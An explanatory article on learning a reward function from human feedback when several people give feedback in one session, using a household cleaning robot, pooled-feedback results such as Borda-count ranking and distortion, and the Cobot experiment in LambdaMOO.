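# Learning a reward function when several users give feedback in one session

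## How a learner infers a reward from feedback, and why it assumes one user

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system uses a person's feedback to estimate what that person wants, instead of pursuing an objective that a programmer wrote beforehand. It estimates a reward function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for that person. The system then chooses actions that score well under its estimate.

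Learners infer rewards from feedback because people are bad at writing objectives down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example about a vacuum robot. If the robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, its best plan is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. A robot that asks its owner which result they prefer might learn that they don't want this.

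A session is one continuous run in which the learner acts, receives feedback and updates its estimate of the reward function. Most reward learning methods make the single-user assumption, which is that all the feedback in a session comes from one fixed reward function. A change of user is the point in a session when a different person starts giving the feedback, and it breaks the assumption if the two people want different things. This can happen, for example, when one member of a household takes over a robot from another, or when a second person starts using a shared account.

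### Feedback as a noisy choice

A person can compare two results and pick one. They can rate a single result, with a thumbs up or a score. Or they can correct the machine, say by pushing a robot arm off the path it was following. These look like different kinds of data, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers them. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the person tends to choose options with higher reward. In a comparison, the options are the two results on show. A thumbs up amounts to choosing what the robot did over what the person had expected it to do, and a thumbs down to the reverse. For a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, each standing for the path the robot would follow if it bent its motion to fit. (Switching the robot off counts too. The person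 could have let it carry on, and didn't.)

Comparisons are the easiest case to write down. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and, as *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) recounts, began as a way to rank competitors in sports:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))\right)}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the person's rewards for the two outcomes. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 along the logistic curve as r(A) increases relative to r(B). *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people chose between pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, compares this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

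The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, so a learner has to fix the zero point. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes it by making all the scores sum to zero.

The remaining symbol, β, is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably a person's answers follow their own reward function. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option. As β grows without limit, the probability that they pick the better option approaches 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* that earlier work mostly left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by hand.

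That is partly because β is hard to estimate. It multiplies the reward gap, so a gap of 2 with β = 1 gives each answer the same probability as a gap of 1 with β = 2. Comparisons alone, however many, can't distinguish a strong preference from a reliable answerer. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, which the experimenter already knows. Ghosal and colleagues gave people such a function, asked for feedback consistent with it and measured how often they made mistakes. They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. A learner that overestimates a person's reliability treats each mistake as strong evidence, and the probability it assigns to that mistake under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

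### Ana, Ben and one update

For example, a cleaning robot might have two modes, one quiet and slow and the other quick and loud. Two people, Ana and Ben, live with it. Ana values the quiet mode 2 units more than the quick one, and Ben values the quick mode 2 units more than the quiet one. Both have β = 1. The robot occasionally asks the person in charge which mode they prefer. Ana answers for the first part of the session, and then Ben takes over.

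| | Reward for quiet and slow | Reward for quick and loud | Chance of answering "quiet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |

The 0.88 is 1/(1 + e⁻²). Each user gives the answer they favour about seven times in eight, and gives the other by mistake the rest of the time.

Now suppose the robot considers only these two reward functions, "quiet by 2" and "quick by 2", and starts out giving each a probability of one half. Ana answers "quiet". Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of that answer under it, then rescales so that the results sum to 1:

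$$P(\text{quiet by 2} \mid \text{"quiet"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88$$

A second "quiet" raises the probability to 0.98. Each "quiet" multiplies the odds in favour of "quiet by 2" by e², about 7.4, and each "quick" divides them by the same factor. The robot's belief therefore depends only on the tally, the number of "quiet" answers minus the number of "quick" ones. Two "quiet" answers and two "quick" ones, in any order, leave the robot at even odds.

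Multiplying the probabilities of all the answers under the same r assumes a single user. If one reward function produced all the answers, this is correct and their order doesn't matter. If Ben took over halfway, their order is the main clue to the change, and multiplying the probabilities discards it. The consequences go well beyond leaving a robot stuck at even odds.

Researchers know about the single-user assumption but still make it by default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the conditions of the Bradley–Terry model, as independence across pairs with "no annotator effects", and adds that these conditions often don't hold in practice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses one set of reward weights for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off switch.

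### Learning during a session and learning from a stored dataset

The best-known use of the Bradley–Terry model is in training chat assistants, where learning mostly happens offline. In the standard recipe, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it, developers collect a dataset of comparisons and fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. They then train the assistant against that model. Such a dataset holds many people's answers. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe reward models trained on the aggregate preferences of many crowdworkers, and they object to reducing many people's desires to a single function. But developers can inspect the whole dataset before any system acts on it, and they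 can sort it by person if they recorded who gave each answer.

A learner in a session has no pause between learning from feedback and acting on it. For example, *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes a robot that learns a reward function from a person's pushes during the task. When the person pushes it closer to one table, it also moves closer to the next table it comes to. The advantage of learning a reward function over memorising a path is that one correction carries over to places where the person never pushed the robot. But a mistaken estimate also affects the robot's behaviour in those places straight away. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) extended real-time updating to three types of feedback at once.

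Some of this work loosens the independence condition. Leading methods had treated each push as independent, but *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) introduced a method that interprets a series of pushes together, because a person may first steer a bag of groceries around an obstacle and only then correct where it ends up. The method still assumes that all the pushes express one person's objective.

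In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training an agent and its reward model at the same time, with the user in the loop. They explicitly limited their scope to aligning a single agent to a single user. They left the important questions of whose preferences to follow and how to trade them off to other work.

### A reward parameter drawn once

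The assumption is most exact in assistance games, models in which a robot helps a person whose reward function only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. At the start of the game, a state of the world and a reward parameter, θ, are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. The person sees θ and the robot doesn't. At each step, both see the state, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same payoff, which is the person's reward as defined by θ, and the world moves to its next state. Unlike the state, θ has no time index, and the definition describes the reward parameters as "static".

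This makes the mathematics much simpler. In a general cooperative game where each player has private information, a planner has to allow for everything each player might privately have seen so far, and the general algorithms take doubly exponential time. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, which the person sees once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game therefore reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, where the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. With 100 states of the floor and two candidate reward functions, there are 200 hidden states, however long the session lasts. If the person instead received a new private signal with two possible values at every step, there would be over a million possible private histories after twenty steps.

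The robot can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, so it doesn't need to keep the transcript of the session. For the cleaning robot, that belief is a single number, the probability of "quiet by 2", which is another form of the tally.

Planning can still take a lot of computation, because the planner has to choose a whole decision rule for the person, with one action for every value that θ might have. If there are two possible answers, there are four such rules for two reward functions and 1,024 for ten. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) aimed to reduce this computation. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals where earlier work had fewer than 20. With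 a simulated builder, the assistant cut the builder's actions from about 200 to 158 while the pair finished more of the house. It also reduced the number of actions real players needed.

Later work still draws the goal only once. In AssistanceZero, each episode starts with one house as the goal, and the goal stays the same until the episode ends. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) also draws the goal at the start, and identifies a class of games in which one well-chosen human action fully reveals it to the robot. Complete certainty after one step is an excellent result as long as the goal stays fixed. But Bayes' rule can't change a probability of exactly 1, so later feedback can't change the robot's belief, even if it comes from a different user.

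A fixed reward function can still describe wants that change. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had written that a person's reward may differ from one episode to the next but never within one. The blog post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* replies with hunger as a counterexample. People want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. A single fixed function of food and hunger describes this, even though it looks like two alternating reward functions. Shah agreed that a complicated enough reward function can fit any behaviour, and took this as a reason to choose the prior carefully.

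The same approach works for the household. "Quiet while Ana is in charge, quick while Ben is" is one fixed reward function, provided that the robot can see who is in charge. The problem arises when a fixed reward function leaves out the user's identity, and its severity depends on what the robot knows about that identity.

### What the robot knows about who is speaking

Feedback may arrive labelled with the identity of the person who gave it, because Ana and Ben each use their own phone or the robot recognises their voices. The robot can then estimate Ana's reward function from her answers alone and Ben's from his, but it still has to decide whose wishes to act on.

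The number of users may also be known even though the feedback is unlabelled. In a house known to have two residents, for example, the robot may be unable to identify who gave each answer. It then has to sort the answers by person and estimate two reward functions at once, and either task would be fairly easy if the other were already done. Ten answers can come from two people in 1,024 ways. Knowing that there was exactly one handover makes the sorting much easier, because the change can then fall in only nine places.

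The problem is hardest when the robot knows neither the users' identities nor how many users there are. Ten answers can be grouped by user in 115,975 ways if the number of users isn't fixed. Choosing the grouping by goodness of fit always favours more users, because assigning a separate user to every answer fits each answer as well as possible. The learner therefore needs a built-in bias toward fewer users, which can't be learned from the data.

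One robot can face all three situations in an evening. Instructions from Ana's phone are labeled with her name, but a shout from the next room isn't labeled, and once guests arrive, nobody has told the robot how many people are in the house.

### Changes of mind and careless answers

If the answers change from "quiet" to "quick", Ben may have taken over from Ana, or Ana may have changed her mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health, and later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The paper's model lets θ change from step to step, partly in response to what the machine does.

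If Ana came to prefer quick by 2 units at the moment Ben would have taken over, the robot would receive the same answers with the same probabilities, so it couldn't tell the two cases apart from the answers alone. A handover involves two reward functions, and Ana's is still accurate; she may be back in ten minutes. If Ana has changed her mind, there is only one person, and the question is whether her earlier preferences should still count. Carroll and colleagues liken weighing one person's preferences over time to weighing those of different people, with the added difficulty that the machine can influence how a person changes.

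With enough answers, carelessness is distinguishable from a change of user. If Ana gets tired and her β drops to 0, she answers "quiet" half the time, whereas Ben answers "quiet" 12% of the time. A model with a fixed β can't account for Ana's tiredness, just as a model with a fixed reward function can't account for Ben. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) criticised most human models in the field for staying static throughout an interaction, even though a user's energy and motivation can vary.

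Giving each person their own β helps with careless answers, but it can also hide a disagreement. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates one shared set of rewards and a separate β for every crowdworker, from 1 for a reliable worker through 0 for one who answers at random to −1 for an "adversarial" one. If the shared rewards are Ana's, the model gives Ben a β of exactly −1. On the single question of quiet or quick, a person who wants the opposite gives the same answers as a person who answers backwards. Separating them requires a question on which Ana and Ben agree. If asked whether the robot should knock over the vase in the hall, an adversarial worker would tend to say yes, and Ben would not.

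## What goes wrong when the feedback comes from several users

If Ben takes over from Ana mid-session, the cleaning robot keeps following Ana's preference long after she has left the room. If they keep swapping, the robot can learn a reward function that matches neither person's preferences. Both failures come from how a single-user learner combines its evidence.

### Why the order of the answers makes no difference

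The learner scores each candidate reward function r by its likelihood, which Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write as a product with one factor per answer:

$$L(r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{answer}_i \mid r)$$

The same r appears in every factor, which is why the order drops out.

Suppose a session has ten "quiet" answers followed by ten "quick" ones. Answers with that tally can come in 184,756 different orders, and any single reward function gives them all the same probability. The best-fitting one describes a user who is indifferent between the two options, and it gives each order a probability of roughly one in a million. But if Ana gave the first ten answers and Ben the last ten, this exact sequence had a probability of about 8%, which is about 80,000 times higher. The learner can't use this evidence of a handover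 because all its hypotheses assume a single user for the whole session.

Reinforcement learning grew out of control problems, where, as Lambert and colleagues point out, designers could assume stable rewards, but people's preferences drift. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adds a time index to the reward function. The usual model is then the special case in which an old answer counts as much as a new one.

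### The delay after a handover

Suppose again that the robot compares only "quiet by 2" with "quick by 2", so that each "quiet" answer adds 2 to the log-odds that the user prefers quiet, and each "quick" answer subtracts 2. Out of ten answers, Ana says "quiet" 8.8 times on average and "quick" 1.2 times, a difference of 7.6. The log-odds are therefore about 15, which is odds of roughly four million to one.

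Now Ben takes over. Each of his answers lowers the log-odds by about 1.5 on average, so he needs about ten of them to bring the robot back to even odds. Until then it cleans quietly, and if it cleans once per answer, Ben loses about 20 units of reward. The number of answers Ben needs grows with the number Ana gave, so if she had given a hundred, he would need about a hundred.

Changing the rationality parameter β doesn't shorten the wait. If the robot assumes β = 2, each answer moves the log-odds by 4, which doubles both Ana's lead and the effect of each of Ben's answers, so he still needs about ten. But a higher assumed β does make the robot more confident in the meantime, as Ghosal and colleagues proved in general, and that confidence can prolong the delay if the robot chooses its own questions. In their experiments on choosing between types of feedback, the robot picks the question with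 the highest expected information gain. At odds of four million to one, a question about quiet and quick has almost no expected gain. If each question carries even a small penalty, such a robot would stop asking before Ben could give his ten answers.

*Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) describes a similar problem with a robot that helps a person reach whichever goal it estimates is likely. The experiments simulated people who steered towards one coffee cup for a while and then tried to reach another. In one version of the system, the longer they had steered towards the first cup, the harder it was to switch. The person's inputs selected the goal while the robot was unsure, but only adjusted the path to that goal once the robot was confident, so the person could no longer select the other cup. Changing the training to encourage uncertainty fixed this. The experiments simulated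 one person changing their mind, but a second person taking over the controls would have been stuck in the same way.

### The reward function of nobody in particular

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben swap often, and that Ana gives 70% of the answers. The robot with two hypotheses still becomes certain. The tally grows by about 0.3 per answer in Ana's favour, so after fifty answers the log-odds are around 30 and the robot effectively ignores Ben's preferences.

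A robot that can fit any difference between the two modes does something else. It finds the pooled reward, which is the single reward function fitted to the feedback of several people as if they were one. The share of "quiet" answers is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 65%. The fitted difference is whatever makes the Bradley–Terry model predict that share:

$$\ln\frac{0.652}{0.348} = 0.63$$

The average of the two people's differences, weighted by each person's share of the answers, is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. So the robot picks the mode that is better on average but underestimates how much the choice matters. This could change its behaviour. If quiet cleaning used extra electricity worth 0.7 units, it would still be worthwhile under the average but not under the pooled reward.

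The gap arises because the logistic curve flattens out. Pooling averages the probabilities of the answers, and the probabilities stop rising long before the rewards do. With preferences of unequal strength, the pooled reward can even point the wrong way:

| Who gives the answers | "Quiet" answers | Pooled difference | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben: 70% prefer quiet by 2, 30% prefer quick by 2 | 65.2% | quiet by 0.63 | quiet by 0.8 |
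| 70% prefer quiet by 1, 30% prefer quick by 6 | 51.2% | quiet by 0.05 | quick by 1.1 |
| 70% prefer quiet by 1, 30% prefer quick by 60 | 51.2% | quiet by 0.05 | quick by 17.3 |
| 50% prefer quiet by 2, 50% prefer quiet by 1 | 80.6% | quiet by 1.42 | quiet by 1.5 |

In the second household, one person slightly prefers quiet and the other strongly prefers quick. The pooled reward slightly favours quiet, although the weighted sum of rewards favours quick. Making the second person's preference ten times stronger barely changes the fit, because that person was already saying "quick" nearly every time.

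In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say the pooled reward belongs to a "mythical" user, and they measure how badly real users can fare when a system serves that user. They define distortion as the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the learned policy. In the second household, if each person's less-liked mode counts as 0, quick has an average utility of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and quiet has 0.7. A learned policy that chooses quiet therefore has a distortion of 1.8 / 0.7, or about 2.6.

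Some of this loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and let β set how sharply the answers follow them, so the second household has β = 6. They proved that if each user answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. At β = 6 this is about 3. The proof uses a small minority that cares a lot about one option and a majority that cares slightly about all the others, in proportions that make every comparison come out at 50%. The favoured option is then worth far more on average, and the answers hold no trace of it. Pooled fitting has a worse guarantee than this. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, matches the bound exactly.

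All of this treats the average of people's rewards as the right target, and I'd be wary of leaning on that for a household.

The user who seems to prefer quick "by 6" might have only a mild preference and a high β. The weights are also debatable, since they only reflect who answered most often.

### Pooling as a vote

With more than two options, a reward function learned from pooled feedback can favour something that none of the users likes. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulates two people who compare coffees at different temperatures. One loves iced coffee and the other loves hot coffee. For each comparison, one of them is picked at random to taste two cups and name the better one, and nobody records who it was. A model that assumes all the answers come from one person learns to serve lukewarm coffee,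 which neither of them enjoys but each prefers to the other's favourite.

The same model recovers both peaks when the feedback comes from a single person who likes both iced and hot coffee. Two people with strong and opposite tastes produce a different pattern of answers, with many comparisons near 50%, and no single reward function with two peaks reproduces it. Dumoulin and colleagues then repeated the test with a language model and two simulated annotators, one favouring short sentences and one favouring long ones. The trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did.

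Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to pooled feedback ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. The result applies to any "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the feedback but doesn't reach the reward model, such as who is answering.

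The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. Write p(a, c) for the share of answers that prefer a to c, and σ for the logistic curve. At the maximum of the likelihood, every option a satisfies

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The right side is the option's observed wins, added up over all its rivals, and the left side is the wins that the fitted rewards predict. So the fit has to get each option's total right, even when it can't get the individual comparisons right. The predicted total rises with the option's own reward, and therefore the option with more wins gets the higher reward. The result assumes unlimited data, comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function free to take any values. (The original proof includes a penalty that keeps the rewards small; *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025)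 gives a version without it.)

The Borda count always agrees with the majority of answers when there are two options, but it can overturn that majority when there are more. Suppose the robot also has three mopping modes. Ana worries about the floorboards and gives each of them a reward of −6. Ben gives each of them 1, halfway between his rewards for quiet and quick. Ana still provides 70% of the answers. Quiet beats quick in 65% of comparisons, as before. But quiet beats a mopping mode in 78% of comparisons, and quick beats one in 92%, because Ben prefers mopping to quiet cleaning and quick cleaning to mopping. The Borda count is therefore 0.75 for quiet and 0.78 for quick. Adding the mopping modes changes the pooled reward from favouring quiet by 0.63 to favouring quick by about 0.12.

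No user's opinion of quiet or quick has changed. In every pair of modes with different average rewards, most answers favour the mode with the higher average, yet the pooled fit still gets the order wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist, and that no learning algorithm can always recover the order of the average rewards from unlabelled comparisons, however many it receives.

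Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it. The Borda count gives little extra weight to extreme preferences. The researchers note that this can also be a protection, since a system that always served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

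The effect was also tested on real data, with two labelling instructions in place of two people. Raters had judged chatbot responses by helpfulness in half of the dataset and by harmlessness in the other half. The reward models were then tested on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both halves.

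A voting rule also gives voters a reason to lie. With only one of the mopping modes included, quiet beats quick when everyone answers honestly, with Borda counts of 0.72 and 0.63. But if Ben always picks quick when it is offered and always picks mopping over quiet, quick wins by 0.69 to 0.66. He gains by choosing mopping over quiet, even though he doesn't especially want mopping.

The choice of questions also matters. If the robot rarely asks about mopping, those comparisons carry little weight and quiet comes out ahead again. Gölz and colleagues found that when the system also has to stay close to its original behaviour, as chat assistants usually do in training, an uneven choice of pairs can make the distortion of pooled fitting grow exponentially with β. With correlated pairs, the distortion has no upper limit.

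### Disagreement read as carelessness

So far the robot has been given β, but it could instead estimate β along with the reward. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that does this. It keeps a joint belief about the reward function and β, and when a person's input looks unlikely under every reward function it considers, its belief shifts towards a low β. The method is meant for cases where the person cares about something missing from the robot's model, such as how close a cup stays to the table. A low β then indicates that the robot's model can't explain the input.

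The model also leaves out the second user. Suppose the robot considers "quiet by 2" and "quick by 2" but estimates β from the pooled answers. The best fit is "quiet by 2" with β = 0.31, because 2 × 0.31 gives the pooled difference of 0.63. The robot infers one person who prefers quiet and picks the wrong mode 35% of the time, when there are actually two people who each pick the wrong mode 12% of the time. If Ana and Ben gave equal numbers of answers, the best fit would be β = 0, which describes a person who answers at random, and the robot would learn nothing about what either of them wants, even though both have clear preferences.

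This is still a safer mistake than keeping β at 1 and becoming certain that everyone wants quiet. But mistaking two users for one careless user suggests the wrong remedy. Collecting more answers and averaging them is the right response to a careless user, but with two users it only estimates the pooled reward more precisely.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can mistake a gap in its model for slight noise, and they expect that much more input would eventually reveal the gap. Here, more answers to the same question won't reveal it if the robot ignores the order of the answers, because one careless person with β = 0.31 would say "quiet" 65% of the time, just as Ana and Ben do between them. Other evidence can sometimes show whether the answers come from one careless person or from two people like Ana and Ben.

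For chat assistants, there is good evidence that disagreement between users shouldn't be put down to carelessness by default. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators had compared the same pairs of responses. Once the researchers had set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. Over 75% involved matters such as the length or complexity of the response, or a prompt that people could reasonably read in different ways. Errors in the responses were a factor in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers agreed with each other only moderately well when sorting the causes.

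Standard reward models predicted about as strong a preference on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where everyone agreed. Training on every annotator's answer, instead of the majority's, did not fix this.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal if the task calls on people's own beliefs and experience. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) instead assumes one true reward function that most users follow, with some noise, and looks for minorities whose answers consistently differ. This approach can detect that Ben's preference differs from Ana's, but it treats Ana's as the true one because she is in the majority.

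### When pooling does no harm

Pooling works well when people want the same things. In the last row of the table, both people prefer quiet, one by 2 and the other by 1, and the pooled difference of 1.42 is close to the average of 1.5. If Ben shared Ana's preference, her ten answers would help the model learn his. Barreto and colleagues show that when all users agree, a model that tells them apart can't predict any better than a pooled one and may need more data to match it. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general trade-off. Pooling different people biases the estimate, while fitting each person separately makes it noisier because each fit has less data. For someone who has answered only twice, a slightly biased estimate may well be better than a noisy one.

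Users can also differ without changing the pooled ranking of the options. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this ranking matches the ranking by average reward if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, with mild conditions on the distribution's shape. Random quirks of taste might come close to meeting these conditions. A household split over noise doesn't, because whoever likes quiet more than average likes quick less, so the departures aren't independent.

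The other harmless case is when people want a compromise. If Ana and Ben are both at home while the robot cleans, they have to share one mode, and a medium setting might suit them better than taking turns. This doesn't apply when the robot serves one of them at a time. Barreto and colleagues describe that situation as a game in which the player picks an option either before or after learning who the user is. If the robot has to choose before it knows who is in charge, it does best by always choosing quiet, which matches that person's answer 65% of the time. If it can choose afterward, it can match their answer 88% of the time.

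A household that wants a compromise may still not want the one that the pooled reward represents. The pooled reward understates strong preferences, and it gives Ana's preferences 70% of the weight because she gave 70% of the answers. She may have answered more often only because she is at home more.

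## Keeping a separate reward estimate for each known user

If every answer is labeled with the user's name, the cleaning robot can keep one tally for Ana and another for Ben. This removes the delay after a handover, because Ana's ten answers no longer count against Ben. His first "quick" raises the robot's confidence that he prefers quick from 50% to 88%. With a shared tally, he needed about ten answers to get back to 50%. Ana's tally stays as it was until she returns.

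The drawback is that each person's estimate relies only on that person's answers, and most people don't give many. An experiment from 2000 shows what happens with real users.

### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users move between the rooms of a mansion, talk to each other, and interact by typing verbs such as "hug". Cobot was a software agent that logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. In *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) describe how it began by answering questions about who talked to whom and became one of the most popular characters in the room. They then used reinforcement learning to let it act unprompted. This version ran from 10 May to 10 October 2000, according to *Cobot* by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues.

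Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users it hadn't yet seen interact, or comment on the mood of the room. Four actions started a conversation about sports or politics, some with a sentence from the *Boston Globe*. The last two started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a feeling and everyone who shares it joins in.

Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted some ordinary verbs as weaker feedback, such as "hug" for approval and "spank" for disapproval. It credited all feedback to its most recent unprompted action. This introduced some noise because Cobot also replied to people's remarks, and users sometimes rewarded a reply instead.

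Every command in LambdaMOO comes from a named character, so Cobot did not have to work out who was giving feedback. It kept a separate value function for each user, which estimated the total reward that each action would eventually bring from that user. It also kept a separate description of the situation for each user, which included how active the user was, how many of their usual companions were present, which kinds of verbs people had used recently, which room Cobot was in and whether it was repeating an old roll call. Another feature always equaled 1 when the user was present, and its weights captured what the user liked regardless of the situation. To choose an action, Cobot mixed the policies it had learned for the people in the room.

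Isbell and colleagues could instead have given Cobot a single value function for the whole community, with the list of people present as part of the state. They rejected this partly because Cobot would have had to learn how much identity matters. The state would also have needed a yes-or-no feature for each of about 250 users, which allows around 10^75 combinations, and they had fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month to learn from. They also worried that a few enthusiasts would give most of the feedback and end up controlling Cobot for everyone. *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (Shelton, 2000), whose method Cobot used, argues more generally that merging several users' rewards into one number can discard vital information and lead to incorrect solutions.

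Over the five months, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions. About one in twenty drew feedback, for a total of 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users. The worry about enthusiasts was justified, since one user, "User M", gave nearly a fifth of the feedback, on 594 actions, while 218 of the 254 users gave feedback 20 times or fewer.

Cobot learned almost nothing about most users' preferences, and its policy for them stayed close to a random choice among the nine actions. It learned a lot about a few users. User M's policy chose roll calls with probability 0.99. "User S", who gave feedback 69 times, liked comments on the mood of the room, and the policy chose those with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 at random. Cobot shifted its actions significantly towards either user's preferences when that user was in the room and chose more evenly again when they left, which a single-user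 learner can't do after a handover.

Some preferences depended on circumstances. User O disliked roll calls more when there had already been several. User P would follow Cobot to its home, where the two were usually alone, and seemed to want different things from it there.

The average reward Cobot received fell over the five months, even as it learned what Users M and S wanted. Isbell and colleagues suggest that people in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May might have bored them by October, and that satisfied users stopped bothering to say so. Both M and S gave less feedback of either kind as Cobot came to match their preferences. A learner that scores silence as zero will therefore confuse satisfied users with indifferent ones. These effects also make average reward a poor measure of success with human users.

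The experiment doesn't show how much the separate estimates helped, because no version of Cobot with a pooled estimate ran alongside for comparison. The clearest success, User M, was also an easy case, because this user had one strong preference and gave hundreds of pieces of feedback.

### When a shared estimate is better than your own

How many answers does a person have to give before their own estimate is more accurate than a pooled one? Suppose a user prefers one mode by d and answers the same question n times. The standard error of the fitted difference is then roughly

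$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

For Ben, p is 0.88, so after ten answers the robot can estimate his preference of 2 only to within about 1. There is a 28% chance that all ten answers are "quick". In that case the best-fitting difference is infinite, so the robot needs a prior to keep the estimate at a sensible size.

The pooled reward, which favours quiet by 0.63 when Ana gives 70% of the answers, is wrong by 2.63 for Ben however many answers go into it. By the formula above, his own estimate becomes more accurate after about two answers. (The formula is crude for such small numbers, but it is clear that he doesn't need many.)

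In the household where both people prefer quiet, one by 2 and the other by 1, the pooled difference is 1.42. That is only 0.42 too high for the person with the milder preference, who would have to give about 29 answers before a separate estimate did better.

The right choice depends on how much the users disagree, which the robot doesn't know at the start. They may also disagree about some things and not others. Ana and Ben want different cleaning modes, but neither wants the robot to break a vase, so there is no reason to make each of them teach it that separately.

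### Shared features and personal weights

One solution is to split the reward function into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to one person:

$$r_u(x) = w_u \cdot \phi(x)$$

Here φ(x) is a list of numbers, called reward features, that describe the outcome x and are the same for all users. The vector w_u holds user u's weights, which measure how much that person likes or dislikes each feature. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results.

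Suppose the robot uses two features, quietness and speed. The quiet mode is (1, 0) and the quick mode is (0, 1). Ana's weights are (2, 0) and Ben's are (0, 2), which gives the same rewards as before. If the manufacturer adds a medium mode at (0.6, 0.6), the robot can calculate that this mode is worth 1.2 to each of them, although neither has tried it. It can also predict that Ana would pick quiet over medium about 69% of the time.

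Everyone's answers help the robot learn the features, but only Ben's answers affect his weights. For a guest who has never used the robot, it has to learn only two weights, which takes far fewer answers than learning a whole reward function.

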